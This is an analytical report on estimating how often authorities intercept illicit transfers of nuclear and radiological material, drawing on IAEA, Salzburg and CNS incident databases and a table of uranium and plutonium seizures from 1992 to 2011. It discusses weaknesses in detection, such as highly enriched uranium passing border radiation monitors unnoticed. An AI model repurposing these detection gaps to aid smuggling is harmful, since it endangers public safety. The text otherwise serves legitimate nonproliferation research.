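# Estimating interception rates for illicit weapons-related transfers from enforcement records

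## What an interception rate is and why records do not show it

Illicit trafficking in weapons-related goods is the unauthorised acquisition, sale or movement of materials and equipment that could be used in a nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological weapon. Police, customs officers and intelligence services stop some of these transfers, which then appear in seizure reports, court files and databases. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps one such database from states' voluntary reports. It listed 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026), and the IAEA linked 359 of them, nearly 8%, to likely trafficking or malicious use.

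The interception rate is the share of attempted illicit transfers that authorities stop. If smugglers make 100 attempts and authorities stop 30, the rate is 30%. Enforcement records don't show this rate because they leave out the transfers that authorities never detected. The total number of attempts is therefore unknown, and researchers have to infer the rate.

### The goods in question

The most dangerous goods are the weapon-usable materials, highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium. Uranium is highly enriched when the isotope uranium-235 makes up at least 20% of its weight, compared with about 0.7% in natural uranium. Separated plutonium is plutonium chemically extracted from used reactor fuel. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary classes both as "direct use" material, which a bomb-maker could use without further enrichment. Some well-publicised cases fall just outside the definition.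 At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing on nuclear smuggling, one speaker cited two men arrested in Istanbul with uranium enriched to 17%.

Amounts are usually compared with the IAEA's "significant quantity", which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 contained in highly enriched uranium. That much uranium-235 is contained in about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, or 125 kg enriched to 20%. The IAEA defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount from which making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded", allowing for losses in processing. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that it is a planning figure for inspectors, often mistaken for the minimum a bomb requires, and that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium instead of 8.

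Radioactive sources are used in hospitals, factories and laboratories, and cannot produce a nuclear explosion. New Paradigms Forum's *Preventing Nuclear Smuggling* describes the worry as a "dirty bomb", in which ordinary explosives scatter radioactivity over the surroundings. Dual-use goods, such as many machine tools, pumps and industrial chemicals, have both civilian and weapons uses. Most trade in them is lawful, but a transfer is illicit if it lacks a required licence or relies on a false account of who will use the goods.

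### Six seizures a year

Three quantities multiply to give the number of cases on file:

recorded catches = attempts × interception rate × reporting rate

The reporting rate is the share of detected incidents that reach a given database. A researcher can observe the left-hand side of the equation but none of the three terms on the right.

A real series makes the difficulty concrete. Stanev and Fetter, in *Estimating the Amount of Nuclear Weapon-usable Material Outside Government Control* (2017), worked with seizures of radioactive material in twelve countries of the Black Sea region, leaving out incidents that were unlikely to involve a black market. From 1991 to 2012 these averaged six a year. In their model that average is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of seizure, and the average alone fixes neither. Assume for simplicity that every catch reaches the record. Then all of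 these years look the same on file:

| Attempts | Interception rate | Catches | Successful transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 75% | 6 | 2 |
| 60 | 10% | 6 | 54 |
| 600 | 1% | 6 | 594 |

If states reported only half their interceptions, six recorded interceptions would represent twelve actual ones, and every estimate of attempts in the table would double.

Fuller records would help pin down the reporting rate, but two unknowns would remain. A panel of the US National Academies faced this problem with illegal border crossings, where the records are far richer than any on nuclear smuggling and include fingerprints that identify repeat crossers. The Department of Homeland Security did not give the panel its arrest database, but the panel concluded in *Administrative Data on Undocumented Migration Across U.S. Borders* that access would probably not have changed its finding, because arrest records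 contain nothing about the people who got away.

Dividing seizures by searches gives a hit rate, the share of searches that find something, rather than an interception rate. Suppose customs officers search 1,000 vehicles in a day and find ten illicit consignments. The hit rate is 1%, but the interception rate depends on how many consignments smugglers sent that day. It is 83% if they sent twelve and 1% if they sent a thousand. US law calls for the Department of Homeland Security to report how effective its closer, "secondary" examinations are at catching major violators. The department has reported seizures as a percentage of referrals, which is a kind of hit rate. GAO's *Department of Homeland Security* (2026), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, records the department's own explanation that seizures alone cannot show how effective the examinations are, since an examination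 that finds nothing may still have been sound.

### The dark figure

Criminologists have long faced this problem. They call the number of illicit acts missing from records the "dark figure". Biderman and Reiss (1967), in *On Exploring the "Dark Figure" of Crime*, describe it as occurrences that count as crime by some criterion but do not appear in the statistics.

An early workaround, still in use, is to assume that recorded offences stand in a nearly constant ratio to all offences. The statistician Adolphe Quetelet made this assumption when he began to analyse the new French crime figures in the late 1820s. If it holds, a doubling of recorded thefts means that thefts have doubled, and the dark figure of unrecorded offences matters little. Quetelet listed conditions on which the ratio depended, including the integrity of the police and the skill of offenders in avoiding them. *Discovery of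 Hidden Crime* (Kivivuori, 2011) recounts that specialists had given up the assumption by the early twentieth century, because people's readiness to go to the police plainly varied with place, period and social class. The term "dark figure" dates from 1908, when Shigema Oba, a Japanese prosecutor writing a dissertation in Germany, coined *Dunkelziffer*. Oba argued that so many offenders went undetected that punishment could not deter people as much as its defenders believed.

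Nuclear seizures can rise because detection improves, even if smuggling does not. Physics Today's *Nations tackle nuclear terrorist threat* reports that cases involving radioactive material at Sheremetyevo airport near Moscow rose from 2 to more than 60 after the customs service gained a three-stage monitoring system and trained staff. Some of these cases may not have been smuggling, but such a large increase after new equipment arrived is much better evidence of the equipment's effect than of a change in traffic. Reading a rise in seizures as a rise in smuggling relies on Quetelet's assumption that recorded crime is a constant share of all crime, which fails badly here.

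Around 1931, the criminologist Thorsten Sellin proposed as a rule of thumb that a statistic loses value as an index of crime with each procedural step that separates it from the crime. Police reports are therefore a better guide than court figures, and court figures are better than prison rolls. Sellin also noticed that Philadelphia department stores did not report most of the thefts they discovered, an example of a low reporting rate. By the same logic, smuggling convictions are a worse guide to the number of attempts than seizures are, and public counts omit any seizure that a government does not disclose.

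Criminologists partly solved this problem by surveying people anonymously about offences they had committed or suffered, instead of relying on the police. Researchers studying nuclear smuggling have no comparable population to survey. The closest equivalent to a victim survey is a stocktake by the owners of the material, which is far too imprecise. Stanev and Fetter note that the United States acquired 111,700 kg of plutonium by its own estimate and can account for 109,300 kg. Nothing suggests that anyone stole the missing 2,400 kg, and most or all of the gap probably comes from errors in estimating production and waste. But the gap equals 300 significant quantities, so the stocktake would not reveal a theft large enough for a bomb.

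A small count of serious cases could mean either that such trafficking is rare or that it is professional enough to go mostly undetected. Zaitseva and Steinhausler, who built a database of nuclear smuggling incidents, wrote in 2004 that they could not judge which was true of weapons-usable material.

### Where an attempt can end

In an illicit transfer, someone takes material from a site or a vehicle, looks for a buyer, perhaps carries the material over a border, and hands it over. Authorities can stop the transfer at any of these stages, and the interception rate depends on where the counting starts. Suppose there are 100 plots to steal and sell material. Guards foil 40 at the site, undercover police break up 30 of the remaining 60 when the thieves look for a buyer, and border officers catch 6 of the 30 that get that far. The interception rate is 20% at the border and 76% across all stages.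 Both figures are correct, but neither is very informative unless the writer states which stages it covers.

A transfer counts as intercepted only if it is stopped before the handover. Police who trace stolen material to its buyer a month later have recovered it, and may well have prevented its use, but they have not intercepted the transfer. In the example, if police later find the goods from 4 of the 24 completed deals, the interception rate stays at 76%. Stolen radioactive material stays missing more often than not, according to an IAEA finding relayed in ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA report* (2026).

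Incident records mix these outcomes. The IAEA's *Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB)* covers successful, unsuccessful and thwarted acts, from theft and unauthorised possession to attempted sale, as well as scams in which the seller has only harmless material. Counting its entries therefore does not give the number of interceptions.

### Per attempt, per kilogram, per acquirer

Even when the stage is settled, people use "the share we catch" to mean three different things. The interception rate is the share of attempts that are intercepted. The recovery fraction is the share of illicit material, measured in kilograms, that authorities seize or recover. A third rate is the share of would-be acquirers, whether people or groups, who never get what they are after.

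Suppose eight buyers each want one package, and authorities intercept half of all attempts. In the first round, four packages get through. The other four buyers try again, and two succeed. The last two try a third time, and one succeeds while the other gives up. Authorities have intercepted 7 of 14 attempts, an interception rate of 50%. But seven of the eight buyers have their package, so authorities have stopped only 12.5% of buyers. If the seven intercepted packages weigh 100 grams each and the seven successful ones weigh 900 grams each, authorities hold 0.7 kg out of 7 kg, a recovery fraction of 10%.

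In the real record, too, one case can change the total weight far more than the number of seizures. Stanev and Fetter list 21 well-documented seizures of weapon-usable material from 1992 to 2015, with a total weight of 19.72 kg. Their main analysis excludes a 1998 report by Russian security services that employees of a nuclear facility in Chelyabinsk had tried to divert 18.5 kg of highly enriched uranium. Adding that case would raise the number of seizures by 5% and the total weight by 94%.

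The share of attempts that authorities stop can differ from the share of acquirers they stop, because an acquirer can try again. If authorities stop each attempt with probability *p*, and an acquirer makes up to *k* independent attempts, the chance of stopping that acquirer altogether is *p*^*k*. An interception rate of 90% therefore stops only 73% of those who try up to three times and 35% of those who try up to ten times. The demographer Thomas Espenshade's model of border crossing, which the National Academies' *General Approaches to Capture-Recapture Sampling* sets out, assumes that people keep trying until they succeed and face the same odds each time, so everyone eventually gets through. At a 90% interception rate, authorities would record an average of nine catches for each person who succeeded, even though they ultimately kept nobody out.

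This may not carry over well to weapons material, because US border officers send most of the migrants they catch home, free to try again, whereas a uranium smuggler is likely to be jailed and lose the material. Some migrants also give up after being caught, so arrest records cannot separate the chance of capture from the chance of a second try. In survey data for 2009, about a quarter of those caught once were caught again, which fits a 25% interception rate if everyone retried and a 50% rate if only half did.

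Although a high interception rate can fail to stop a persistent buyer, even a low rate per attempt can give authorities a good chance of noticing a large effort. An acquirer who needs a great deal of material may need many successful transfers. The seizures that Stanev and Fetter list average 0.95 kg. If a group had to assemble 25 kg from separate one-kilogram transfers, and authorities stopped just one transfer in ten, they would intercept at least one of the 25 about 93% of the time. This is not the chance of defeating the group, because one loss need not expose the other transfers.

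### Who needs the number

Border agencies want the rate per attempt to measure their own work. For illegal crossings between official entry points, US law defines this rate as arrests and turn-backs divided by the sum of arrests, turn-backs, people whom officers saw but lost, and an estimate of people whom nobody saw. That estimate has to come from a model, and GAO cautions that no one can fully validate it against observed data, a limit that applies to any attempt to count the unobserved. At official entry points, the department runs a programme of check examinations, but the sample is too small to estimate unlawful entries, and officials told GAO that the programme would not operate in fiscal year 2026.

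Analysts of nuclear terrorism care more about rates per kilogram and per acquirer, because they want to know how much material is already loose and how likely a determined group is to collect enough of it. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) holds that such groups can still move nuclear materials along established criminal smuggling routes, despite the detection measures that governments have added since September 2001. That judgement is about what is possible, and estimating the level of risk also requires an interception rate. A newer group of users also needs the per-acquirer rate, to judge whether controls on materials would still stop someone advised by an AI system.

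## What the incident databases record and leave out

Researchers who study nuclear smuggling rely mainly on three databases. The IAEA compiles the official one, the Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB), from government reports. The University of Salzburg keeps the Database on Nuclear Smuggling, Theft and Orphan Radiation Sources (DSTO), which adds press reports to the official material. An orphan source is a radioactive source that nobody has under control. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS), a research institute in California, ran a public database of incidents from 2013 to 2021.

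None of the three databases can show how many transfers went undetected, but comparing them with other counts gives some idea of the reporting rate. If a ministry counts 52 cases and a database lists 21 for the same years, the gap is a rough measure of what the database misses.

### The IAEA's database

The IAEA set up the ITDB in 1995, with records going back to 1993. Each participating state names a point of contact, who sends the agency a notification form for each incident the state decides to report. The database originally covered trafficking, but the IAEA later widened its scope to any incident in which nuclear or other radioactive material is outside regulatory control (Nuclear News, *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport*, 2026). This includes lost industrial sources, contaminated scrap metal and hoaxes by sellers.

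Most entries therefore have nothing to do with smuggling. The IAEA sorts them by intent, judging from what the state wrote on its form. Nuclear Engineering International gives the totals to the end of 2025:

| Group | Link to trafficking or malicious use | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Confirmed or likely | 359 | 8% |
| II | Too little information to judge | 1,120 | 24% |
| III | Absent or unlikely | 3,147 | 68% |

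Group I is the closest thing to an official count of nuclear smuggling, though it also includes some fraud. It grows slowly. BusinessLIVE's *Trafficking of radioactive material limited, IAEA data shows* (2024) reports six such incidents in 2023, slightly more than in 2022 but fewer than in 2021.

Group II consists mostly of stolen or missing material, plus cases in which someone held material without permission and the state could not establish why. Some of these were presumably the start of a smuggling attempt. The number of known cases stays at 359 if none were, and rises to 1,479, about four times as many, if all were. This range does not include incidents that nobody detected.

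Group III also matters to someone interested only in bomb material. In the IAEA (2019) fact sheet covering 1993 to 2018, 18 of the 33 incidents involving highly enriched uranium were in Group III. In some Group III incidents, scrapyards received metal contaminated with enriched uranium. Such finds show that a state lost control of material at some point, but they are not interceptions, because there was apparently no illicit transfer to stop.

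The groups are fairly new, so older figures are easy to misread. Zaitseva and Steinhäusler (2014), in *Nuclear Trafficking Issues in the Black Sea Region*, cited an IAEA count of 419 incidents of unauthorised possession and related crimes from 1993 to 2012. The IAEA later put Group I at only 285 incidents for the longer period from 1993 to 2018. It had changed its categories between the two counts, and possession without a known motive now belongs in Group II. Joining the two series would therefore show a false decline in trafficking.

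In 2025 only 34 of the 145 participating states reported anything, which is typical. The number was 34 in 2016 (IAEA, *2017 Fact Sheet*, 2017), 49 in 2018, 31 in 2023 (IAEA, 2024) and 32 in 2024 (IAEA, 2025). The totals don't show whether a state that reported nothing had no incidents, failed to notice them, or noticed them and kept quiet.

Reports also arrive late. States reported 236 incidents in 2025, up from 147 in 2024, but the IAEA attributes the rise to retrospective reporting. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency's *ISCN Newsletter No.0346* (2025) puts the Group I total at 353 at the end of 2024, so Group I grew by only six in 2025. The IAEA warned in 2019 that its counts for the previous two years would probably rise because investigations take time. The most recent year in any ITDB chart is therefore provisional. A change in one state's reporting practice also raised the totals for 2006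 and 2007.

Participating states have full access to the database, while INTERPOL, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime and the World Customs Organization have limited access. The public gets a yearly fact sheet with totals and a few examples. Confidentiality presumably makes governments more willing to report embarrassing losses, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how the IAEA classified a case.

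### Databases built partly from the press

The DSTO was meant to record incidents that governments do not confirm. By 2014 it held more than 3,000 cases going back to 1991. Its entries are confidential too, so other researchers depend on the tables and counts published by the people who maintain it.

CNS made its entries public. According to Meyer's *CNS Global Incidents and Trafficking Database, 2020-2021 Report*, its staff searched official reports and news in eleven languages and found 1,558 incidents from 2013 to 2021. An incident qualified if nuclear or other radioactive material was outside regulatory control, whether by accident or on purpose. Meyer attributed 64% of the incidents in 2020 and 2021 to "human failure". In a typical case, a technician in Huntington Beach, California, drove off with an unsecured moisture gauge, which fell from the back of the truck. Only ten of the 352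 incidents in those two years involved nuclear material, and none of it was sufficient in quality or quantity for a nuclear weapon.

The database also covers countries unevenly. Only Belgium, Canada, France, Japan, South Korea and the United States routinely publish their incidents. Of the 169 incidents CNS recorded worldwide for 2021, 150 were in the United States. A map of such data mainly shows which governments publish. Even among these six countries, a low figure is hard to interpret. Belgium reported one to three incidents every year from 2013 to 2019 and then none in 2020 or 2021, and its regulator did not reply when CNS asked why.

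By 22 February 2023, CNS had stopped updating the database, though its website still offered the old data for download. Meyer describes the database as the only public one that records incidents. The public record for events after 2021 is much thinner, consisting of the IAEA's yearly totals, a downloadable file of ITDB data to 2024 on the agency's data platform, press coverage, and whatever national regulators choose to publish.

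### Setting one list against another

Several official counts and databases cover roughly the same incidents, so comparing them gives a crude test of coverage. The first four comparisons below draw on figures in Zaitseva and Steinhäusler, and the last two draw on Meyer.

| Incidents | One count | Another count | Second as share of first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide, 1993–99 | DSTO, official and press reports | ITDB | Just over 50% |
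| Nuclear material taken in Russia, 1992–95 | Nuclear ministry, 52 | DSTO, 21 | 40% |
| Radioactive sources stolen in Ukraine, about 1989–2012 | Ukrainian authorities, 112 | DSTO, 18 | 16% |
| Other trafficking cases in Ukraine, about 1989–2012 | Ukrainian authorities, 95 | DSTO, 98 | About equal |
| Loss of control in Russia, yearly | Health authorities, about 200 | CNS, about 6 | 3% |
| Worldwide, 2020–21 | CNS, 352 | ITDB, 231 | 66% |

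None of these percentages is strictly a reporting rate, because the categories don't quite match. Victor Yerastov, who headed the Russian nuclear ministry's material accounting division, gave the figure of 52 in 1999 for diversions at the ministry's own facilities. The DSTO's 21 are nuclear thefts anywhere in Russia, so some of them may not be among Yerastov's 52, in which case the database recorded less than 40% of the ministry's cases. On the other hand, the ministry may have counted as diversions some losses that the Salzburg researchers would not class as theft.

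The mismatch is much larger for the health authorities' figures. Russia's consumer-protection and public-health agency recorded 209 cases of lost control over radiation sources in 2018 and 192 in 2019, while CNS had 50 Russian incidents from 2013 to 2021, all from the press. But the agency's count includes people who showed elevated radiation levels at border crossings, whom CNS did not count. The agency published no details, so CNS could neither add its incidents nor work out how many would have qualified. The 3% is therefore probably too low, by an unknown amount. Meyer concludes only that incidents in Russia seem to be about as frequent as in the United States.

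The number of incidents in a database can depend heavily on how an incident is defined. In 2010, officials in two regional Russian customs administrations detected 7,311 attempts to carry radioactive goods across the border and classed 17 as offences. Nearly all the others involved naturally radioactive materials or scrap metal. Either count would be correct, but a database of detections would have about 430 times as many entries as a database of offences.

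Ukraine gives the most informative comparison because the shortfall there varies so much by type of case. The DSTO includes only about one in six of the radioactive source thefts that the authorities registered, but its total for other trafficking cases is almost the same as theirs, although the two totals may not cover the same incidents. A likely reason is that police tend to announce arrests and seizures, while a missing industrial gauge may be recorded only in the regulator's files. If so, press-based databases record failed smuggling attempts better than they record the thefts that supply them.

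For 1993 to 1999, Zaitseva and Steinhäusler found 300 cases worldwide in open sources that states had not confirmed to the IAEA, almost as many as states had confirmed. Press stories are sometimes wrong, so the real gap may be smaller, but it can still matter a great deal for the most dangerous material. The DSTO's list of highly credible cases involving weapon-usable material totals 19.6 kg, of which 11.5 kg comes from four kilogram-size cases in Russia that Russia never confirmed to the IAEA.

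In later years the CNS and IAEA totals were usually similar, until they diverged in 2020 and 2021. Meyer does not explain why, but the American figures partly explain the difference in 2021. CNS counted 150 incidents that year in the United States alone, while the IAEA counted 120 worldwide, so at least 30 American incidents were missing from the IAEA's total when Meyer made the comparison. Late reports may since have closed part of the gap, and the US government may have considered some of the missing incidents too minor to report.

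A ratio worked out from the table for one country and one kind of incident can't safely be used to scale up recorded incidents of another kind or in another country. To match the official count, Russian nuclear thefts in the DSTO would need multiplying by about 2.5 and Ukrainian source thefts by about 6, while other Ukrainian cases would need no correction.

### What unrecovered thefts add

Theft records can include acts that succeeded, because an owner can report material missing even if no one knows where it went. They can therefore give some indication of the dark figure of undetected cases, which seizure records cannot do.

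By the end of 2025, states had reported 730 thefts and attempted thefts to the ITDB. Almost 55% of them, about 400, took place during authorised transport. In more than 59% of those transport cases, or roughly 240, the material has not been recovered. Given these percentages, the "about 400" in the IAEA's press release, which Energy Jobline's *IAEA Database* (2026) reprinted, fits only the total for transport, though readers could easily take it for the number of unrecovered thefts. The release gives no recovery figure for thefts from fixed sites.

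Most radioactive sources that stay missing are not very dangerous. The IAEA ranks sources from Category 1, which can kill a person within minutes if unshielded, down to Category 5. It describes the recovery rate for Categories 1 to 3 as high, because authorities make a concerted effort to find them. For most incidents involving Categories 4 and 5, no follow-up report confirms a recovery. Some of these sources may have been found anyway, since a state may recover a lost gauge without reporting it.

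The 20 thefts that states reported in 2024, according to a JAEA summary, fit this pattern. Eighteen involved sources in Categories 4 and 5, and ten of those were not recovered. The other two involved more dangerous sources, in Categories 2 and 3, and authorities recovered both. The pattern has exceptions. In another incident, whose intent was unclear, a Category 2 source was still missing when the state made its report.

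The recovered share is not an interception rate. Thieves may have dumped some of the recovered devices as worthless, and it is unclear how many of the thefts were attempts at trafficking. Physics Today reports that the IAEA has confirmed a link to trafficking in nearly 4% of thefts, which would be fewer than 30 cases. Many thieves probably wanted to resell the equipment or sell it for scrap. The true share linked to trafficking could be well above 4%, because the motive is unknown in the many thefts classed as Group II.

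Theft reports also depend on the owner noticing the loss, which is much more reasonable to expect for a licensed gauge with a serial number than for uranium powder at a large plant in the 1990s. The most recent successful theft of highly enriched uranium in Russia recorded in the DSTO dates from 1994, but police in Georgia and Moldova were still seizing the material in 2010 and 2011. Zaitseva and Steinhäusler think it had probably left Russian facilities in the 1990s, when security was poor enough for a theft to go undetected. A seizure has therefore sometimes been the first sign that weapon-usable material was missing.

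## The uranium and plutonium seizures of 1992 to 2011

Public records describe about 20 credible seizures of weapon-usable material between 1992 and 2011. The table shows 19 of them, based on a list that Lyudmila Zaitseva supplied in 2015 to the Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative newsroom. The discovery column also draws on Zaitseva and Steinhäusler, Potter and Sokova's *Illicit Nuclear Trafficking in the NIS* (2002), and GAO's 2002 case summaries, *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents*. HEU is highly enriched uranium, and the percentage is the share of the uranium that is uranium-235.

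| Date | Place | Material | Grams | What exposed it | Confirmed to IAEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 1992 | Podolsk, Russia | HEU, 90% | 1,500 | Arrest over other thefts | No |
| Jul 1993 | Andreeva Guba, Russia | HEU, 36% | 1,800 | Guards found fuel rods missing | No |
| Nov 1993 | Polyarny, Russia | HEU, 20% | 4,500 | Tip from a man asked to find a buyer | No |
| Mar 1994 | St Petersburg, Russia | HEU, 90% | 2,972 | Security service arrested the sellers | Yes |
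| May 1994 | Tengen, Germany | Plutonium | 6.2 | Police search on another matter | Yes |
| Jun 1994 | Landshut, Germany | HEU, 88% | 0.8 | Undercover buyer | Yes |
| Jul 1994 | Munich, Germany | Plutonium | 0.2 | Police investigation | Yes |
| Aug 1994 | Munich airport, Germany | Plutonium | 363 | Undercover buyer | Yes |
| Dec 1994 | Prague, Czech Republic | HEU, 88% | 2,730 | Anonymous tip | Yes |
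| Jun 1995 | Moscow, Russia | HEU, 21% | 1,700 | Sting | Yes |
| Jun 1995 | Prague, Czech Republic | HEU, 88% | 0.4 | Police investigation | Yes |
| Jun 1995 | České Budějovice, Czech Republic | HEU, 88% | 17 | Police investigation | Yes |
| May 1999 | Rousse, Bulgaria | HEU, 73% | 10 | Suspicious border guard | Yes |
| May 2000 | Elektrostal, Russia | HEU, 21% | 3,700 | Arrest during attempted sale | No |
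| Jul 2001 | Paris, France | HEU, 73% | 0.5 | Tip, then a detector | Yes |
| Jun 2003 | Sadakhlo, Georgia | HEU, 89% | 170 | Border detector, perhaps with a tip | Yes |
| Early 2006 | Tbilisi, Georgia | HEU, 89% | 79.5 | Undercover buyer | Yes |
| Mar 2010 | Tbilisi, Georgia | HEU, 89% | 18 | Seized in the city, past the border | Yes |
| Jun 2011 | Chisinau, Moldova | HEU, 73% | 4 | Undercover buyer | Yes |

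The seizures total 19.57 kg. Seven kilogram-size cases, the last in 2000, account for 97% of this amount. The five seizures since then come to only 272 grams.

The four large cases that Russia never confirmed to the IAEA make up 59% of the total weight. Confirmation shows that a government has acknowledged a case, but the evidence may still be weak. Journalists have documented the Podolsk theft in some detail, although Russia did not report it. Russia did report the St Petersburg seizure, but Potter and Sokova found no independent corroboration and no sign of a prosecution. Some Russian analysts suspected that officials had invented or altered the case to have something to give the IAEA.

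### Why the lists disagree

Published lists of these seizures usually have 18 to 21 entries. Zaitseva and Steinhäusler count 19 cases in their text, but their table has only 18 because it omits the half-gram Paris seizure. Fedchenko (2017) reprinted that table in *Nuclear Forensics as Nuclear Material Analysis for Security Purposes*. Stanev and Fetter list more cases, but the total weight of the material is almost the same because most of the disputed seizures are tiny.

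GAO counted 20 cases by 2001 alone. It left out the 3.7 kg from Elektrostal and included six finds not on Zaitseva's list. The largest of the six was 920 grams of uranium fuel pellets, enriched to 30%, that Georgian police seized in Batumi in April 2000. Four of the others involved a few grams of plutonium or less.

Totals differ far more when compilers disagree about what counts as a case. For roughly the first decade, Potter and Sokova counted more than 42 kg and the IAEA counted 8.73 kg. The higher figure includes the large Russian cases that the IAEA lacked, the 18.5 kg that workers reportedly tried and failed to steal in Chelyabinsk, and about 2 kg that went missing from an institute in Sukhumi, Georgia.

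The recorded weight of a single seizure can vary between sources. The table lists the Rousse sample at 10 grams, but laboratory reports give 4 grams. Early accounts put the Paris seizure at 5 grams, ten times the amount the laboratory received.

### How the thefts came to light

A chemical engineer at the Luch research institute in Podolsk stole 1.5 kg of uranium in small amounts over five months in 1992. No stock check exposed the theft, and police discovered the uranium only after arresting him on suspicion of stealing equipment. He had no buyer in mind, and a court gave him three years' probation.

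The theft at the Andreeva Guba naval base is the only case on the list in which guards noticed the loss first. They found fuel rods missing and caught two sailors before the material left the area.

The St Petersburg case also began with an employee. According to the Center for Public Integrity, a machinist at the Elektrostal fuel plant told police that he had carried out about 3 kg. A relative who worked as a butcher kept it in a refrigerator while he and two friends looked for customers at open-air markets. These details make it less likely that the story was invented, but the quantity is doubtful because GAO's summary mentions only about 500 grams in the refrigerator. Security agents arrested the men as they tried to sell the material, but it is unclear how the agents learned of them.

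In Prague, an anonymous caller told police which parked car held 2.7 kg of HEU. The sellers had brought it into the country by train and spent about six months looking for a buyer. Czech police recovered two small samples the following June. Those samples and the one from Landshut appeared to come from the same source as the Prague material, so one theft may account for four rows of the table.

In 2003, officers at Georgia's border with Armenia used American-supplied detectors to find about 170 grams of uranium on an Armenian courier, although someone may have warned them that he was coming. He served two years in prison. In 2010, police in Tbilisi seized 18 grams of uranium of the same enrichment from Armenia and identified the 2003 courier as the supplier.

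The 2006 case is the most informative about border detectors, because police knew of a crossing that the equipment missed. An undercover Georgian agent found a Russian seller in North Ossetia and insisted on completing the deal in Tbilisi. The seller carried about 80 grams of HEU past radiation monitors on both sides of the border without setting off an alarm, and police arrested him in the city. Zaitseva and Steinhäusler think the instruments were probably not sensitive enough for HEU, which gives off much less radiation than many industrial sources.

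The table also gives a rough upper limit on the share of packages that border checks caught. Investigators suspect that all the material came from Russia. If so, the 13 packages seized outside Russia had all left the country, and border officers found only two of them, at Rousse and Sadakhlo. Border checks would then have caught at most 15%, and any packages that crossed a border and were never seized would lower the rate. Counting the Batumi pellets, which monitors at the Georgian border may have detected, would raise the limit to 3 of 14, or 21%.

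This limit assumes that the list contains every border seizure. It also mostly reflects past conditions, because seven of the 13 seizures date from 1994 and 1995, before many countries installed radiation monitors. In the 2006 case, the police had arranged for the seller to cross the border.

A larger sample shows the same dependence on police work. Of 130 profit-motivated trafficking cases that Zaitseva and Steinhäusler counted in the Black Sea region from 1991 to 2012, police and intelligence services broke up 118 and border services 12. Some of the 118 would never have involved a border crossing, so 12 in 130 is not a border interception rate. But the figures do show that smugglers are usually caught while looking for a buyer. Most of the early thieves were employees who acted alone and looked for customers after the theft. A thief who already had a buyer would not need to approach strangers,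 so these cases reveal little about how often police would stop such a thief.

### The 18.5 kg in Chelyabinsk

In December 1998 the head of the Federal Security Service in Chelyabinsk province, a centre of the Russian nuclear weapons industry, announced that his officers had stopped a group of employees from stealing 18.5 kg of nuclear material. An atomic energy ministry official later said it was HEU. Nobody has published the enrichment or named the facility. At 90% enrichment, the material would contain about 16.7 kg of uranium-235, two-thirds of the IAEA's significant quantity. Yerastov, the ministry's head of material accounting, said such an amount would be enough for a bomb.

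According to Potter and Sokova, the security service intervened before the plotters had removed anything. If the account is true, people watching the workforce intercepted the plot at the earliest possible stage. Most trafficking lists omit the case because no material left the site. Lists of seizures would also omit other plots foiled on site, so they undercount enforcement successes as well as failures.

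There are good reasons to doubt the story. The announcement came two days before Russia's annual holiday for its security services, and no reports of a trial followed. Some Russian researchers suspect that the provincial office made the case up to impress Moscow. Ministry officials had privately denied it before Yerastov spoke publicly, though some senior US analysts still believed it. The case originated with a single organisation and has no known defendants, so it is too weak to use in a calculation.

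### Rousse, Paris and Chisinau

Three small seizures over twelve years have caused more alarm than most of the kilogram-size ones. On 29 May 1999, border guards at Rousse, on the Danube between Bulgaria and Romania, became suspicious of a nervous driver and found a document mentioning uranium-235, then a lead container holding a glass ampoule of black powder. The driver said he had bought the powder in Moldova and failed to sell it in Turkey. Bulgaria had no law against possessing nuclear material, so the court could convict him only of a customs offence, and it released him for time served with a reduced fine (Smith, 2021, *Case Studies of a Nuclear Forensics Examination*).

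In July 2001, informants told French security services that a known con man in Paris was offering 30 kg of HEU. Officers searched his apartment and garage with radiation detectors and found nothing, then detected a sample in his van. A Moldovan official told the Center for Public Integrity that the uranium had travelled to Paris by air from Chisinau.

In June 2011, an undercover buyer in Chisinau deposited more than $330,000 in a bank as a first payment for uranium. When the middlemen produced a sample, Moldovan police arrested them. The alleged leader, a former Russian colonel living in the breakaway region of Transnistria, escaped, reportedly to Russia. Moldova asked Russia several times for information about him and received no answer.

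Each of the three samples was a powder in a sealed glass ampoule, held in a lead cylinder lined with yellow wax. The uranium in all three also matched. The figures below come from Smith and from Keegan, Kristo and colleagues, in *Nuclear Forensics*.

| | Rousse 1999 | Paris 2001 | Chisinau 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powder seized | 4 g | 0.5 g | 4.4 g |
| Uranium-235 | 72.7% | 72.6% | 72.7% |
| Uranium-236 | 12.1% | 12.2% | 12.1% |
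| Last purified | Autumn 1993 (±50 days) | November 1994 (±100 days) | December 1992 (±1 year) |

The matching uranium-236 content is the strongest evidence of a common source. This isotope forms when uranium is irradiated in a reactor, and 12% is a very unusual amount. Together with traces of plutonium, it shows that the powder came from reprocessed reactor fuel. Three unrelated sources would be very unlikely to produce the same mixture in the same packaging.

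The purification dates come from measuring how much of the uranium has decayed into other elements since a plant last purified it. The Rousse and Paris dates are about a year apart, well beyond the measurement error, so Keegan and colleagues concluded that the two powders were probably from different batches. The method assumes that the plant removed all the thorium, a decay product. If some remained, the powder would look older than it was. The Chisinau date is too imprecise to distinguish that sample from the Rousse one.

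US officials told the Center for Public Integrity that the evidence pointed to Mayak, a large reprocessing complex in the closed city of Ozersk in the Urals. In 2002, GAO had called Mayak the probable source of the Rousse sample. Smith describes the exact source as inconclusive but rules out North America. In 2004, American scientists gave half a gram of the Rousse uranium to the Bochvar institute in Moscow and paid $50,000 for an independent analysis. The institute confirmed the measurements but said that any nuclear state with suitable facilities could have made the material.

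Russia has not acknowledged a loss. When the Center for Public Integrity asked in 2015 about a stolen cache, a senior executive of Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, said the question came from "spy plots" and that no nuclear material anywhere was out of control.

### A bomb's worth or a shelf of samples

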